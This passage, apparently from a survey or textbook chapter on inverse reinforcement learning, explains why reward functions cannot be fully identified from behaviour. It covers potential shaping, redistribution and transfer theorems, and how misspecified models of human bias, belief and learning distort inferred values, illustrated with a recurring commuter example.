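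The totals agree because the potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's transitions are. People's behaviour may therefore not show whether they want something for its own sake or as a means. A student who sits through lectures to get a degree can act exactly like one who enjoys the lectures and cares less about the degree.

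*Redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose someone spends an afternoon trying to repair a clock and has a 50% chance of succeeding. One reward function gives 10 for a working clock and 0 for a broken one, while another gives 5 for the afternoon whether or not the clock works. The average is 5 in both cases, so a person with either reward function would make the same choices. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a result that cannot happen, since that reward doesn't affect the average.

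Together, shaping and redistribution can remove nearly everything of interest from a reward function. For example, let Φ be the value of each state under the reward function of the commuter who cares only about travel time, with the original timetable. Φ is −43.4 at home, −25 halfway along the direct line, −20 at the interchange if the connecting train is waiting, −50 there if the train has gone, and 0 at the office.

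| Step of the journey | Minutes reward | After shaping | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board the direct train | −25 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Second leg on the direct line | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Board the other train, and the connection holds | −20 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Board the other train, and the connection fails | −20 | −21.6 | 0 |
| Second leg with the connection | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second leg without it | −50 | 0 | 0 |

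The connection holds on four days out of five, so 5.4 and −21.6 average to zero, and redistribution can replace both with 0. This leaves only a "boarding reward", which describes a commuter who dislikes getting on the direct train but doesn't care about saving time or reaching the office. No record of journeys under this timetable can distinguish that commuter from one who minds how long the journey takes.

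The same construction works for any reward function. The resulting reward function scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one, so it contains little more than the person's policy. This is a problem for the argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because an IRL algorithm can return the boarding reward, which is the policy "change trains" written as a reward function.

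### How much each behavioural model reveals

Which changes to a reward function an observer can't detect from behaviour depends on the observer's model of how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate identified these changes for the three most common models: optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy (Ziebart's later model, in which the person gets some reward for keeping their choices random). The table assumes that the observer knows β for Boltzmann rationality and the weight on randomness for maximum causal entropy.

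| Does the behaviour stay the same after... | Optimal | Boltzmann | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| potential shaping? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| redistribution? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| positive scaling? | Yes | No | No |
| making a bad action even worse? | Yes | No | No |

A perfectly rational person reveals the least about their preferences. If the commuter always changes trains, the direct train could be worse by four minutes or by four hundred. If they could also cycle, the record wouldn't show whether they prefer cycling to the direct train, which would matter if the usual route closed. A Boltzmann-rational commuter sometimes takes a worse route, and how often they do so shows how much worse it is. This inference depends on having the right model of the mistakes, which "Models of people who make mistakes, and the cost of a wrong model" covers.

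For the maximum-entropy model, there is a formula for every reward function that fits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version for policies that change over time. Leaving out the time index, and with a weight of one on randomness, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ · E[ν(s′)]

where ν can be any function of the state. The observer picks whatever values they like for ν, and there is exactly one reward function that produces both the observed policy and those values. The data fix the first term, and the other two are potential shaping.

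In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function that may depend on the state, the action and the next state has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 values. A policy has only 10 × 3 = 30 independent values, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Even a perfectly known policy therefore leaves 370 of the reward function's 400 dimensions undetermined, although many of these concern transitions that can't happen.

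*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result partly to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and states that rewards for state-action pairs stay ambiguous up to shaping however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding theorem for continuous states and actions. Researchers can pick one reward function from the family by convention, for instance by setting some of the rewards to zero, but that choice is not evidence that the person has that reward function.

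Still, the ambiguity can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues' test is whether all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended use. For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, they do if the machine acts in the same environment as the person and with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. So under these two models, every reward function that fits the person's behaviour ranks all policies correctly, including those the person would hardly ever follow. Under the optimality model, the reward functions that fit are only guaranteed to agree on which policies are best, except in trivially small environments.

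### When the agent's abilities change

This guarantee no longer holds when the agent's abilities change. Suppose a machine takes over the clock repair and succeeds nine times out of ten. An attempt is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the outcome reward, and still 5 under the tinkering reward. If another use of the afternoon is worth 7, the person should choose it under both reward functions. But the machine should repair the clock only if the outcome reward is correct.

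In a Markov decision process, an agent's skill is part of the transitions, so a more capable machine in the same workshop is technically in a different environment. The repairs on the commuter's line also change the environment. They make the direct train the better choice under the minutes reward, but it remains worse by 4.1 under the boarding reward.

A similar problem arises when a machine discounts the future differently from the person it learns from. In the two-step example, rewards of 0 then 10 and rewards of 4.5 then 5 are both worth 9 to a person with γ = 0.9. To a machine with γ = 0.99, they are worth 9.9 and 9.45. If the machine could take an immediate reward of 9.6 instead, it should refuse under the first reward function and accept under the second.

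#### Measuring the difference

To quantify such errors, researchers need a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Comparing them number by number is misleading. R and 100R are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a family of measures called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison", which work as follows:

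1. Convert each reward function to a standard form, so that differences due to shaping and redistribution disappear.
2. Divide each by its size, so that differences due to scaling disappear.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

In the version the researchers use most, the distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that a machine loses little by pursuing one reward function when the other is correct, relative to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies. A large distance guarantees that the loss can be large. An earlier measure, EPIC (2021), ignores the environment's transitions and has a weaker guarantee. Another, DARD (2022), takes some account of the transitions, but its developers did not prove that it limits the worst possible loss.

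The distance between the minutes reward and the boarding reward is 0 under the original timetable but rises to 1, the maximum, during the repairs.

#### The transfer theorems

Skalse and Abate prove that the commuter's case is typical when an observer sees a complete policy and correctly uses any of the three standard behavioural models.

- If the machine's transitions differ from the person's, then some reward functions that fit the person's behaviour perfectly have different optimal policies for the machine. Whatever the person's policy was, the distances between fitting reward functions range up to 1.
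- If the machine's discount factor differs from the person's, the same is true, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next.

These results hold even if the transition probabilities for the person and the machine differ only slightly, and in only one state. If an action succeeds half the time for the person, adding X to the reward for success and subtracting X from the reward for failure does not change the action's value. For a machine that succeeds 51 per cent of the time, the same change adds 0.51X − 0.49X = 0.02X to the action's value. With X = 1,000, that is 20, which may be more than everything else in the reward function put together.

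The theorems' main limitation, which the example also shows, is that they describe only the worst case. They prove that badly wrong reward functions fit the data, but not how often an algorithm would return one. Few people care enough about a clock to give it a reward of plus or minus 1,000. If the observer has good reason to think X is at most 10, a one-point gain in skill changes the value by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate consider such restrictions on the set of reward functions and find that most of their analysis still applies. But the restriction has to come from outside the data. In Bayesian IRL, two reward functions that predict the same behaviour keep their prior relative odds, however much behaviour the observer sees.

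As the clock example shows, a large gain in skill can cause trouble even when the rewards aren't extreme. Outcomes that a person could never bring about are a worse problem, because the person's behaviour gives no information about how they value them. For example, a machine might be able to make the connecting train wait for the commuter, which would delay 300 other passengers. The commuter never had this power, so their ticket data fit a reward function that heavily penalises delaying those passengers just as well as one that doesn't penalise it at all.

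This limits the argument for architecture independence. Any of the fitting reward functions would work for a machine of any design if it had the person's abilities and discount factor and the behavioural model were right. But people want advanced AI because it could do things they can't, and then it matters which of the fitting reward functions is the true one. When Google Maps researchers applied one region's reward function to another, accuracy dropped. This may have a similar cause, though regional differences in taste could also explain it.

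### Ways to narrow the choice

#### Several environments or discount factors

When one environment reveals too little about a person's reward function, an observer can watch the same person in others. A commuter who wants to save time will switch to the direct train during the repairs, while one with the boarding reward will not. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, under the maximum-entropy model, an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

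Identifying the rewards can take many timetables. Under each one, we can infer only one number from the commuter's choices, the difference in value between the two routes. Two timetables give two numbers, but the journey has five legs, each with an unknown reward. The repairs can therefore rule out the boarding reward without showing what the commuter does care about. It is also hard to see how an experimenter could change a person's discount factor.

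Cao and colleagues also make a less obvious assumption, that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on the result. In the clock example, the outcome reward for attempting a repair would then be 5 for a person who succeeds half the time and 9 for the same person after a good course in clockmaking. The theorem requires one reward function for both situations, so it wouldn't apply. The observer can avoid this problem by treating "the clock works" as a state with its own reward, but only if they already suspect that the result matters.

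However, a machine may not need the exact reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that an inferred reward function transfers to new environments, even if it isn't fully identified, as long as the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. Roughly, this means no environment's transition probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

#### Several people

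People's abilities differ, so they already act in different environments, and some people are more patient than others. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward function but have different transitions and discount factors. Observing both a beginner and a master clockmaker who want working clocks would reveal more about their shared reward function than observing either one alone.

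It is reasonable to assume that two pilots flying the same manoeuvre share a reward function, but this assumption is much harder to defend for human values in general. If a beginner prefers to read a book while a master repairs a clock, the reason may be their different odds of repairing it successfully, or that only one of them likes clocks. The method works only if the observer knows that the second explanation is false.

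#### Tasks chosen by the observer

An observer who can choose the situation can set up a useful one. According to Skalse and colleagues, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also found that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. Tasks are most useful when the remaining reward functions predict different choices. For example, the observer could offer to repair the clock for free, which someone with the outcome reward would accept and someone with the tinkering reward would decline.

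Even an observer with a lot of control can't always infer a reward function precisely. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who tries to infer a follower's reward function from the follower's best responses. The player can change the situation the follower faces by changing their own policy. The goal is to find a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses, rather than the exact one. Even then, in some cases no policy lets the player make the remaining error arbitrarily small.

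#### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another option is to assume that people care about the situations they are in and not about what they do there. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which an observer can recover such a reward function, generalising earlier results by Fu, Luo and Levine, among others. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* states a condition of this kind. The observer can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no potential, apart from a constant one, makes

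Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′) | s, a]

the same for all actions a in each state.

Shaping normally adds different amounts to different actions, so the shaped reward no longer depends only on the state. A potential can go undetected only if, in each state, every available action leads to the same potential on average. The condition therefore holds when people have enough choices with different consequences.

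The commuter example falls far short of the condition. The commuter has a real choice only at home, so the only requirement is that the potential halfway along the direct line equals the average potential at the interchange. The observer can still choose the potentials of four of the five states freely.

The assumption that reward depends only on the state is also questionable for human values. People care about whether they lied, not only about the consequences. A modeller can add states such as "has just lied", but each added state increases the number of rewards to infer.

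#### A preference for simple reward functions

If several reward functions fit the data equally well, the observer might choose the simplest. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach, with priors that favour sparsity (most rewards are zero) and low rank (a few patterns account for all the rewards). Skalse and Abate agree that this can work if the true reward function is probably simple in the same sense and the observer's behavioural model is good enough for reward functions of that type.

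The commuter example shows why the phrase "in the same sense" matters. The boarding reward has one non-zero entry, while the minutes reward has one for every leg of the journey. A preference for sparsity would therefore select the boarding reward, which gives the wrong answer during the repairs. An observer could instead count the features needed to describe each reward function, and "minutes are bad" needs only one. Both are reasonable measures of simplicity, and the ticket data don't favour either.

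#### Asking people to compare outcomes

Asking someone whether they would rather have the clock working or broken separates the outcome reward from the tinkering reward. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If an observer knows how a person ranks all lotteries over trajectories from a given starting state, including trajectories the person could never bring about, then the reward function is ambiguous only up to shaping and positive scaling. This rules out redistribution, so every reward function that fits ranks policies correctly under any transitions, including those of a machine with greater abilities.

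The machine would still need to use the same discount factor as the person, because shaping changes the ranking if the two differ. Its designers can choose its discount factor, so this may be manageable if they can find out the person's. People would also have to give consistent answers about things no one has experienced, such as a train that waits for them at the expense of 300 strangers, and this condition is harder to meet.

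## Models of people who make mistakes, and the cost of a wrong model

Suppose the commuter cares only about travel time but believes the connection fails every other day, when it actually fails one day in five. With the same discount factor as before (0.9) and β = 1, this commuter takes the direct train on about 98 mornings in 100. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula and assumes the commuter knows the true odds will conclude that changing trains bothers the commuter as much as nine extra minutes of travel. That reward function fits the ticket data perfectly, even though the commuter doesn't mind changing trains.

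The Boltzmann formula models mistakes as random. Each choice is a separate draw in which the better option is always more likely, so the mistakes average out over a long record. But if a person makes the same mistake every morning, an observer using the formula will take it for a preference, and more data will only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

Mistakes of this kind include short-sightedness, undue optimism and distorted weighing of gains and losses (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats smoking as a preference could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they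 value.

Researchers call the difference between the assumed model of behaviour and people's actual behaviour *misspecification*. They have tried to reduce it with more realistic models and to work out how much harm the remaining errors do.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues built a model of people who give in to temptation and who may be wrong about the facts. For temptation they used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for

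1 / (1 + k · d)

of its size, where k says how strongly the person discounts the future. With k = 1 per day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. Under the exponential discounting that most IRL algorithms assume, this can't happen. One more day of waiting always multiplies a reward by the same γ, so someone who takes the $100 today would also choose it a month ahead.

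People can deal with their own inconsistent preferences in two ways. A *Naive* agent expects its preferences to stay the same, so it makes plans that it later abandons. A *Sophisticated* agent foresees that its preferences will change and plans around the change.

The researchers illustrated this with a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is Naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, but it passes a donut store and she eats there instead. To see why, suppose the donut is worth 10, the vegetarian meal is worth 15, and k is 1 per step. At the start, the donut store is four steps away and the cafe six, so the donut counts for 10/5 = 2 and the meal for 15/7 = 2.1. Three steps later, the donut counts for 10/2 = 5 and the meal for 15/4 = 3.75. Beth has similar tastes but is Sophisticated, so she reaches the cafe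 by a longer route that avoids the donut store.

Evans and colleagues used Bayes' theorem, as Ramachandran and Amir did, but they assigned probabilities to whole descriptions of a person. Each description covers what the person values and believes, whether and how strongly they discount hyperbolically, whether they are Naive or Sophisticated, and how random their choices are. The program found two good explanations for Alice's walk. Either her choices are very random, or she is Naive and likes the cafe only a little better than the donut store. If she liked the cafe much better, she would have walked past the donuts.

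A person's choice has more possible explanations if the person can have false beliefs. Suppose the noodle shop is closed on the day of Beth's walk. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. The program gives weight to both explanations. An observer who assumed that Beth knew the opening hours would rule out the second.

In a third example, the same person eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and attributes the cafe visit to chance. The full model gives a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the cafe, because the roundabout walk there looks like an effort to avoid temptation.

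#### The comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated "gave in to temptation" as the best explanation of Alice's walk and "avoided temptation" as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people saw one walk each, with no background, and wrote their own explanations. Most mentioned a false belief or a simple preference. Temptation came up less often, and the program also gave it a lower score, since it explains the walks only if the two meals are worth nearly the same. In the third experiment, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the person who had eaten donuts twice preferred the cafe.

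The 54 per cent is weak evidence because its seven-point margin of error includes an even split. The experiments do show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, and that a program can produce similar explanations. But Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody could check whether the judges were right about them. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

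#### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Beth may have been wrong about a fact (whether a shop was open), while the commuter at the start of this section is wrong about the transitions, meaning what tends to happen after an action. Reddy, Dragan and Levine's *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies this second kind of error. Someone steering a robot arm with an unfamiliar control panel may move it the wrong way, and an observer who assumes the person knows the controls will infer the wrong goal. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues showed that estimating what the person believes about the controls makes the inferred reward function more accurate.

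An observer couldn't tell from the ticket data alone whether the commuter believes the connection fails every other day or minds a change as much as nine extra minutes, because the journeys would be the same either way. The observer could find out by watching the commuter on an errand whose purpose is known, such as a race to catch a flight, or by asking how often they think the connection fails.

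### Biases that make inference easier

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that often this isn't so, provided that the observer knows which mistakes the person makes. They started from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

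The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each part of the equation can be wrong in a different way, and the researchers used these errors as models of bias.

| Bias | Change to the equation | What it means for the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Random error (Boltzmann) | An average that favours good actions replaces the maximum | Sometimes takes the slower route |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to a power n, then rescaled | With n = 2, expects the connection to hold on 94 days in 100 instead of 80 |
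| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes get extra probability, or bad ones do | Expects to catch the connection more often, or less often, than they will |
| Distorted gains and losses | A curve flattens large rewards, and losses count c times | A leg of 50 minutes seems only 1.3 times as bad as one of 20 |
| Neglect of duration | The highest reward along the way replaces the sum | Judges the journey by its best leg |
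| Short-sightedness | A lower γ, or planning only h steps ahead | With h = 1, compares only the first legs, 25 minutes and 20 |

The team also included a version of hyperbolic discounting. They simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments, where any of 64 reward functions might be the true one, and gave the observer the correct model of the bias. With enough data, the observer did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every bias except the distortion of gains and losses. Optimism helped most, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1, which, despite the name, describes people who think they have much less control than they do. A more structured grid environment gave similar results.

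The commuter example shows how a bias can help an observer infer preferences. Suppose one commuter cares only about time, and another also minds a change of trains as much as three minutes of travel. If both know the true odds of making the connection and choose optimally, both take the route with a change, so the observer cannot tell them apart. Now suppose both are slightly pessimistic and think the connection holds on seven days out of ten. The first still changes trains, by a margin of 1.4 discounted minutes, but the second takes the direct train, by a margin of 1.3. An observer who knows about the pessimism can then tell from their choices which commuter minds changing trains.

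Chan and colleagues proved that such differences can be arbitrarily large. In some environments, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function, while some biased behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could. This fits the result in the last section that, of the three standard models, optimal behaviour reveals the least about the reward function.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the observer assumed random errors, the inference was sometimes worse than keeping the prior. When the observer knew the type of bias but not its exact strength, the inference was still better than when it assumed random errors.

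All of this comes from simulations, and Chan and colleagues explain why. Experimenters can't assign biases to people, who already have a mixture of them, some perhaps undiscovered. Experimenters also don't know a real person's reward function, so they couldn't check whether the inferred one was correct.

### People who are still learning

The models so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same throughout the record. That is wrong for the commuter in the first month of a new job, or for someone trying different kinds of film before discovering they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such a person's actions, but not the rewards the person gets, and must estimate the reward function as the record grows. They prove what the observer can achieve under each of two assumptions about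 the learner.

A *no-regret learner* loses less and less, on average, by not having known the best action from the start. In the simplest case there is one state, and each action a has a fixed reward R(a). The learner's regret after T choices is

T · R(best action) − Σ R(chosen action)

and the assumption is that regret grows more slowly than T. If it is at most √T, for instance, the average loss per choice is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

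If a person is a no-regret learner, an observer can find the best action by guessing each time that it is the person's latest action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses exceeds the person's regret by at most 1.

But the observer can't learn anything else in general. Consider a commuter who takes the direct train every day from the first morning. The commuter has no regret whether the direct train is far better than the other routes or all routes are equally good, and the observer sees the same record in both cases. Any guess the observer makes will be wrong by a fixed amount every day in at least one case, so the total error grows in proportion to T. No-regret learners may stop taking inferior actions altogether, and then their behaviour doesn't show how much worse those actions are.

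A *Boltzmann learner* keeps taking inferior actions now and then. At each time t, the learner has an estimate R̂ₜ of the reward function and chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(β · R̂ₜ(a)). The estimate approaches the true reward function as the learner learns, and its total error over T steps must grow more slowly than T.

Here the observer can estimate the size of the rewards by counting. If pₜ(a) is the share of past choices that went to action a, the estimate is

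Rₜ(a) = (1/β) · (log pₜ(a) − average of log pₜ over all actions) + a constant

Suppose that over 100 mornings a commuter with β = 1 has taken the direct train 60 times, the route with a change 30 times and the bus 10 times. The direct train is then better than the route with a change by log 2 = 0.69, and that route is better than the bus by log 3 = 1.10. The count includes the mistakes of the first few weeks, but they matter less as the record grows. If the learner's total error grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows roughly like √(T log T), so its average error shrinks towards zero.

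With several states, the same method works separately in each one and estimates the Q-function up to a constant per state. A Q-function changes when the environment does, so the observer still faces the transfer problems from the last section.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| How likely a Boltzmann-rational person is to take each action | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
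| The size of the rewards | Impossible in general | Possible |

Anyone who knows the rewards also knows which action is best, yet the best-action result for the Boltzmann learner is only a conjecture. The likely reason is that the proven error bound divides by the probability of the rarest action, so the guarantee weakens when some action is rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm exists whose error in the second row grows no faster than β√(|A| · T), where |A| is the number of actions, however rare any of them is. They conjecture a similar limit for several states. They also prove that solving the second row would solve the first.

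The positive result holds only if the observer knows β and the learner keeps making random errors of exactly the Boltzmann kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this isn't a realistic model of limited human reasoning either, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to estimate every reward correctly. Their theorems weaken the assumption that people already know what they like to the assumption that they are finding out, but the model still leaves out the systematic biases in Chan and colleagues' table.

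### How much harm a wrong model does

Every model above is still a simplification, and Skalse and Abate argue that this won't change, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. So it matters whether a mostly correct model gives a mostly correct reward function.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) worked out how far a person can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. It counted an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead used the STARC distance from the last section to tell small errors from large ones. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank policies the same way and 1 when they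 rank them in the opposite order. Two reward functions picked at random are usually about 0.5 apart.

They proved that, under the Boltzmann model, the error in the inferred reward function stays below a chosen limit if and only if the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward function is within that limit of the person's own. The commuter with the false belief fails this test badly. This commuter behaves like a Boltzmann-rational one who minds changing trains and would therefore rank the direct train first. Under the commuter's own reward function and the true odds, the route with a change ranks first. Since the example has only one real choice, the distance between the two reward functions is 1.

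#### Errors in the model's parameters

A wrong value of β changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, so it does not change their ranking if the observer sees the person's whole policy.

However, Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy behaviour. As with transfer in the last section, the cause is reward shaping that cancels out under one discount factor but not another. Suppose the person's factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. Adding 890 to the reward for one step and subtracting 1,000 from the next has a net value of zero under the observer's factor but −10 under the person's. Published estimates of how people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01. Skalse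 and Abate left open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

If the observer is even slightly wrong about the transitions the person plans with, the guarantee is again no better than 0.5. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with someone walking on a slippery grid, where a step to the right takes them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, both produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a firm floor, where every step goes straight, a person with the first reward function would walk right and a person with the second would walk left. An observer who watches them on the slippery floor but thinks it is firm will conclude that both like going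 right.

The theorem also covers false beliefs, because a person's behaviour depends on the transitions they expect. The theorem is therefore a problem for any attempt to estimate a person's beliefs approximately and then infer their values.

#### Small errors in the observed behaviour

Skalse and Abate proved that, for any continuous behavioural model, predicting almost the right policy does not guarantee that the model is good enough to infer rewards. A model is continuous if tiny changes in the reward function cause only tiny changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous.

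The simplest counterexample is a commuter who hardly cares which route to take. With β = 1, a commuter who has a 0.02 preference for changing trains does so on 50.5 per cent of mornings, while one who has a 0.02 preference for the direct train changes on 49.5 per cent. Their reward functions are opposites, at a distance of 1, but an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. Observers would make errors of that size even with a perfect behavioural model, because they see a limited number of mornings.

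Skalse and Abate grant that this example isn't very worrying by itself, because a mistake about someone who hardly cares does that person little harm. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't avoid the problem, since the theorem holds even if all reward functions have the same overall size. Shaping can fill a reward function with large numbers that have no effect on behaviour, while the real preference stays as small as before.

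#### A more hopeful bound

Hong and colleagues asked nearly the same question and reached a more hopeful answer. They measured the error in a model of a person by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts data drawn from another.

Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It covers any environment with continuous actions (such as the angle of a steering wheel), any assumed model and any set of observations. For each combination, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes in every state, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward parameters the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate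 sets of parameters.

The person in the proof behaves as the model predicts except at exactly the actions in the data. If the data include a steering angle of 12.31 degrees, this person has a special liking for 12.31 but not for 12.30 or 12.32. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

They then proved that the error stays in proportion if both the person's real behaviour and the assumed model are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, this means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to lose favour never regains it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them choose vanilla. Under this condition,

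expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence)

The average is over the states the person visits, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error, so improving the human model is worth the effort.

The limit's usefulness depends on c. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1, c is at most p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the preferred option. If people pick what they prefer 98 per cent of the time, c is at most 0.02, and the limit allows the squared error to be 100 times the divergence. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as people choose more reliably. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

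In their experiments with grid environments and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward function. They report this both for simulated biases and for a bias they derived from real people's demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate object to this analysis because the distance between two lists of reward parameters is weak evidence of whether they rank policies alike, and because log-concavity is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which explains most of the disagreement. The worst cases for a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions all rely on shaping or redistribution, which Hong and colleagues rule out from the start. Their optimism is justified for human values only if an observer can correctly rule out those changes. The last section gave reasons to doubt this, since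 the restriction has to come from outside the data.

#### Options that the person didn't have

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye and they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

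The researchers sorted errors about a person's options by whether the best option was actually available to the person, and by how the assumed options overlap with the real ones. They simulated each type of error in four small grid worlds with patches of lava, where a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers what they want. Regret here is the reward the robot loses compared with one that knows the person's real options.

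| Was the best option available to the person? | The robot's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Contains all the real options and some false ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves out some and adds some | −0.001 |
| No | Contains all the real options and some false ones | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves out some and adds some | 2.06 |

The median was zero for every type, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. Some errors helped when the best option was available, because they made the robot more confident in something true. Freedman and colleagues proved that errors in the first two rows cancel out on average if each is as likely as its mirror image and the person would make the same choice from either list.

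The average in the last row is high because of a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of nearly 25. In these cases the person picks the best of several bad routes, but every other route on the robot's list is better. The robot therefore sees the person choose the worst route on its list and infers the opposite of the truth, for instance that the person wants to spend as long as possible in the lava. The same error could occur with the commuter. Suppose they have never heard of two faster bus routes, and choose the 50-minute train over a 70-minute one. An observer who knows about the buses but not the 70-minute train would infer that the commuter likes long journeys.

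Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, to make the disasters less likely. This doesn't remove the problem, because the peanut shopper's observer also assumed too many. Mistakes that look natural can also be harmful. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, but the robot thought they had also considered stopping elsewhere. That mistake alone caused a regret of 0.67.

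### What accuracy would be enough

How accurate an observer's model of a person must be depends on the kind of error. The observer can be wrong about the rationality parameter β by any factor without changing the ranking of policies. A small error about discounting or about the person's beliefs is tolerable only if the observer has correctly ruled out the reward functions that would magnify it. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that knowing the right type of bias may often provide most of the benefit, but they don't show how an observer would identify that type in a real person.

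A model can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the person. If the observer's model includes a dislike of changing trains worth nine minutes, it predicts all the mistaken commuter's journeys, so its divergence from the data is zero. Hong and colleagues' theorem, however, uses the divergence at the *true* reward function. That divergence is about 4, because a model of a well-informed commuter who cares only about time predicts a change of trains on 98 mornings in 100, and this commuter changes on two. Nobody can calculate that figure without already knowing what the commuter wants.

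None of the human models in this section has been tested in a way that could show it is accurate enough for inferring human values. Evans and colleagues compared theirs with the opinions of human judges, Chan and colleagues used simulated people, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved theorems about idealised learners. Hong and colleagues used data from real people, but in simple control tasks. Skalse and Abate expect that guaranteeing accurate inferences in real situations will be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so.

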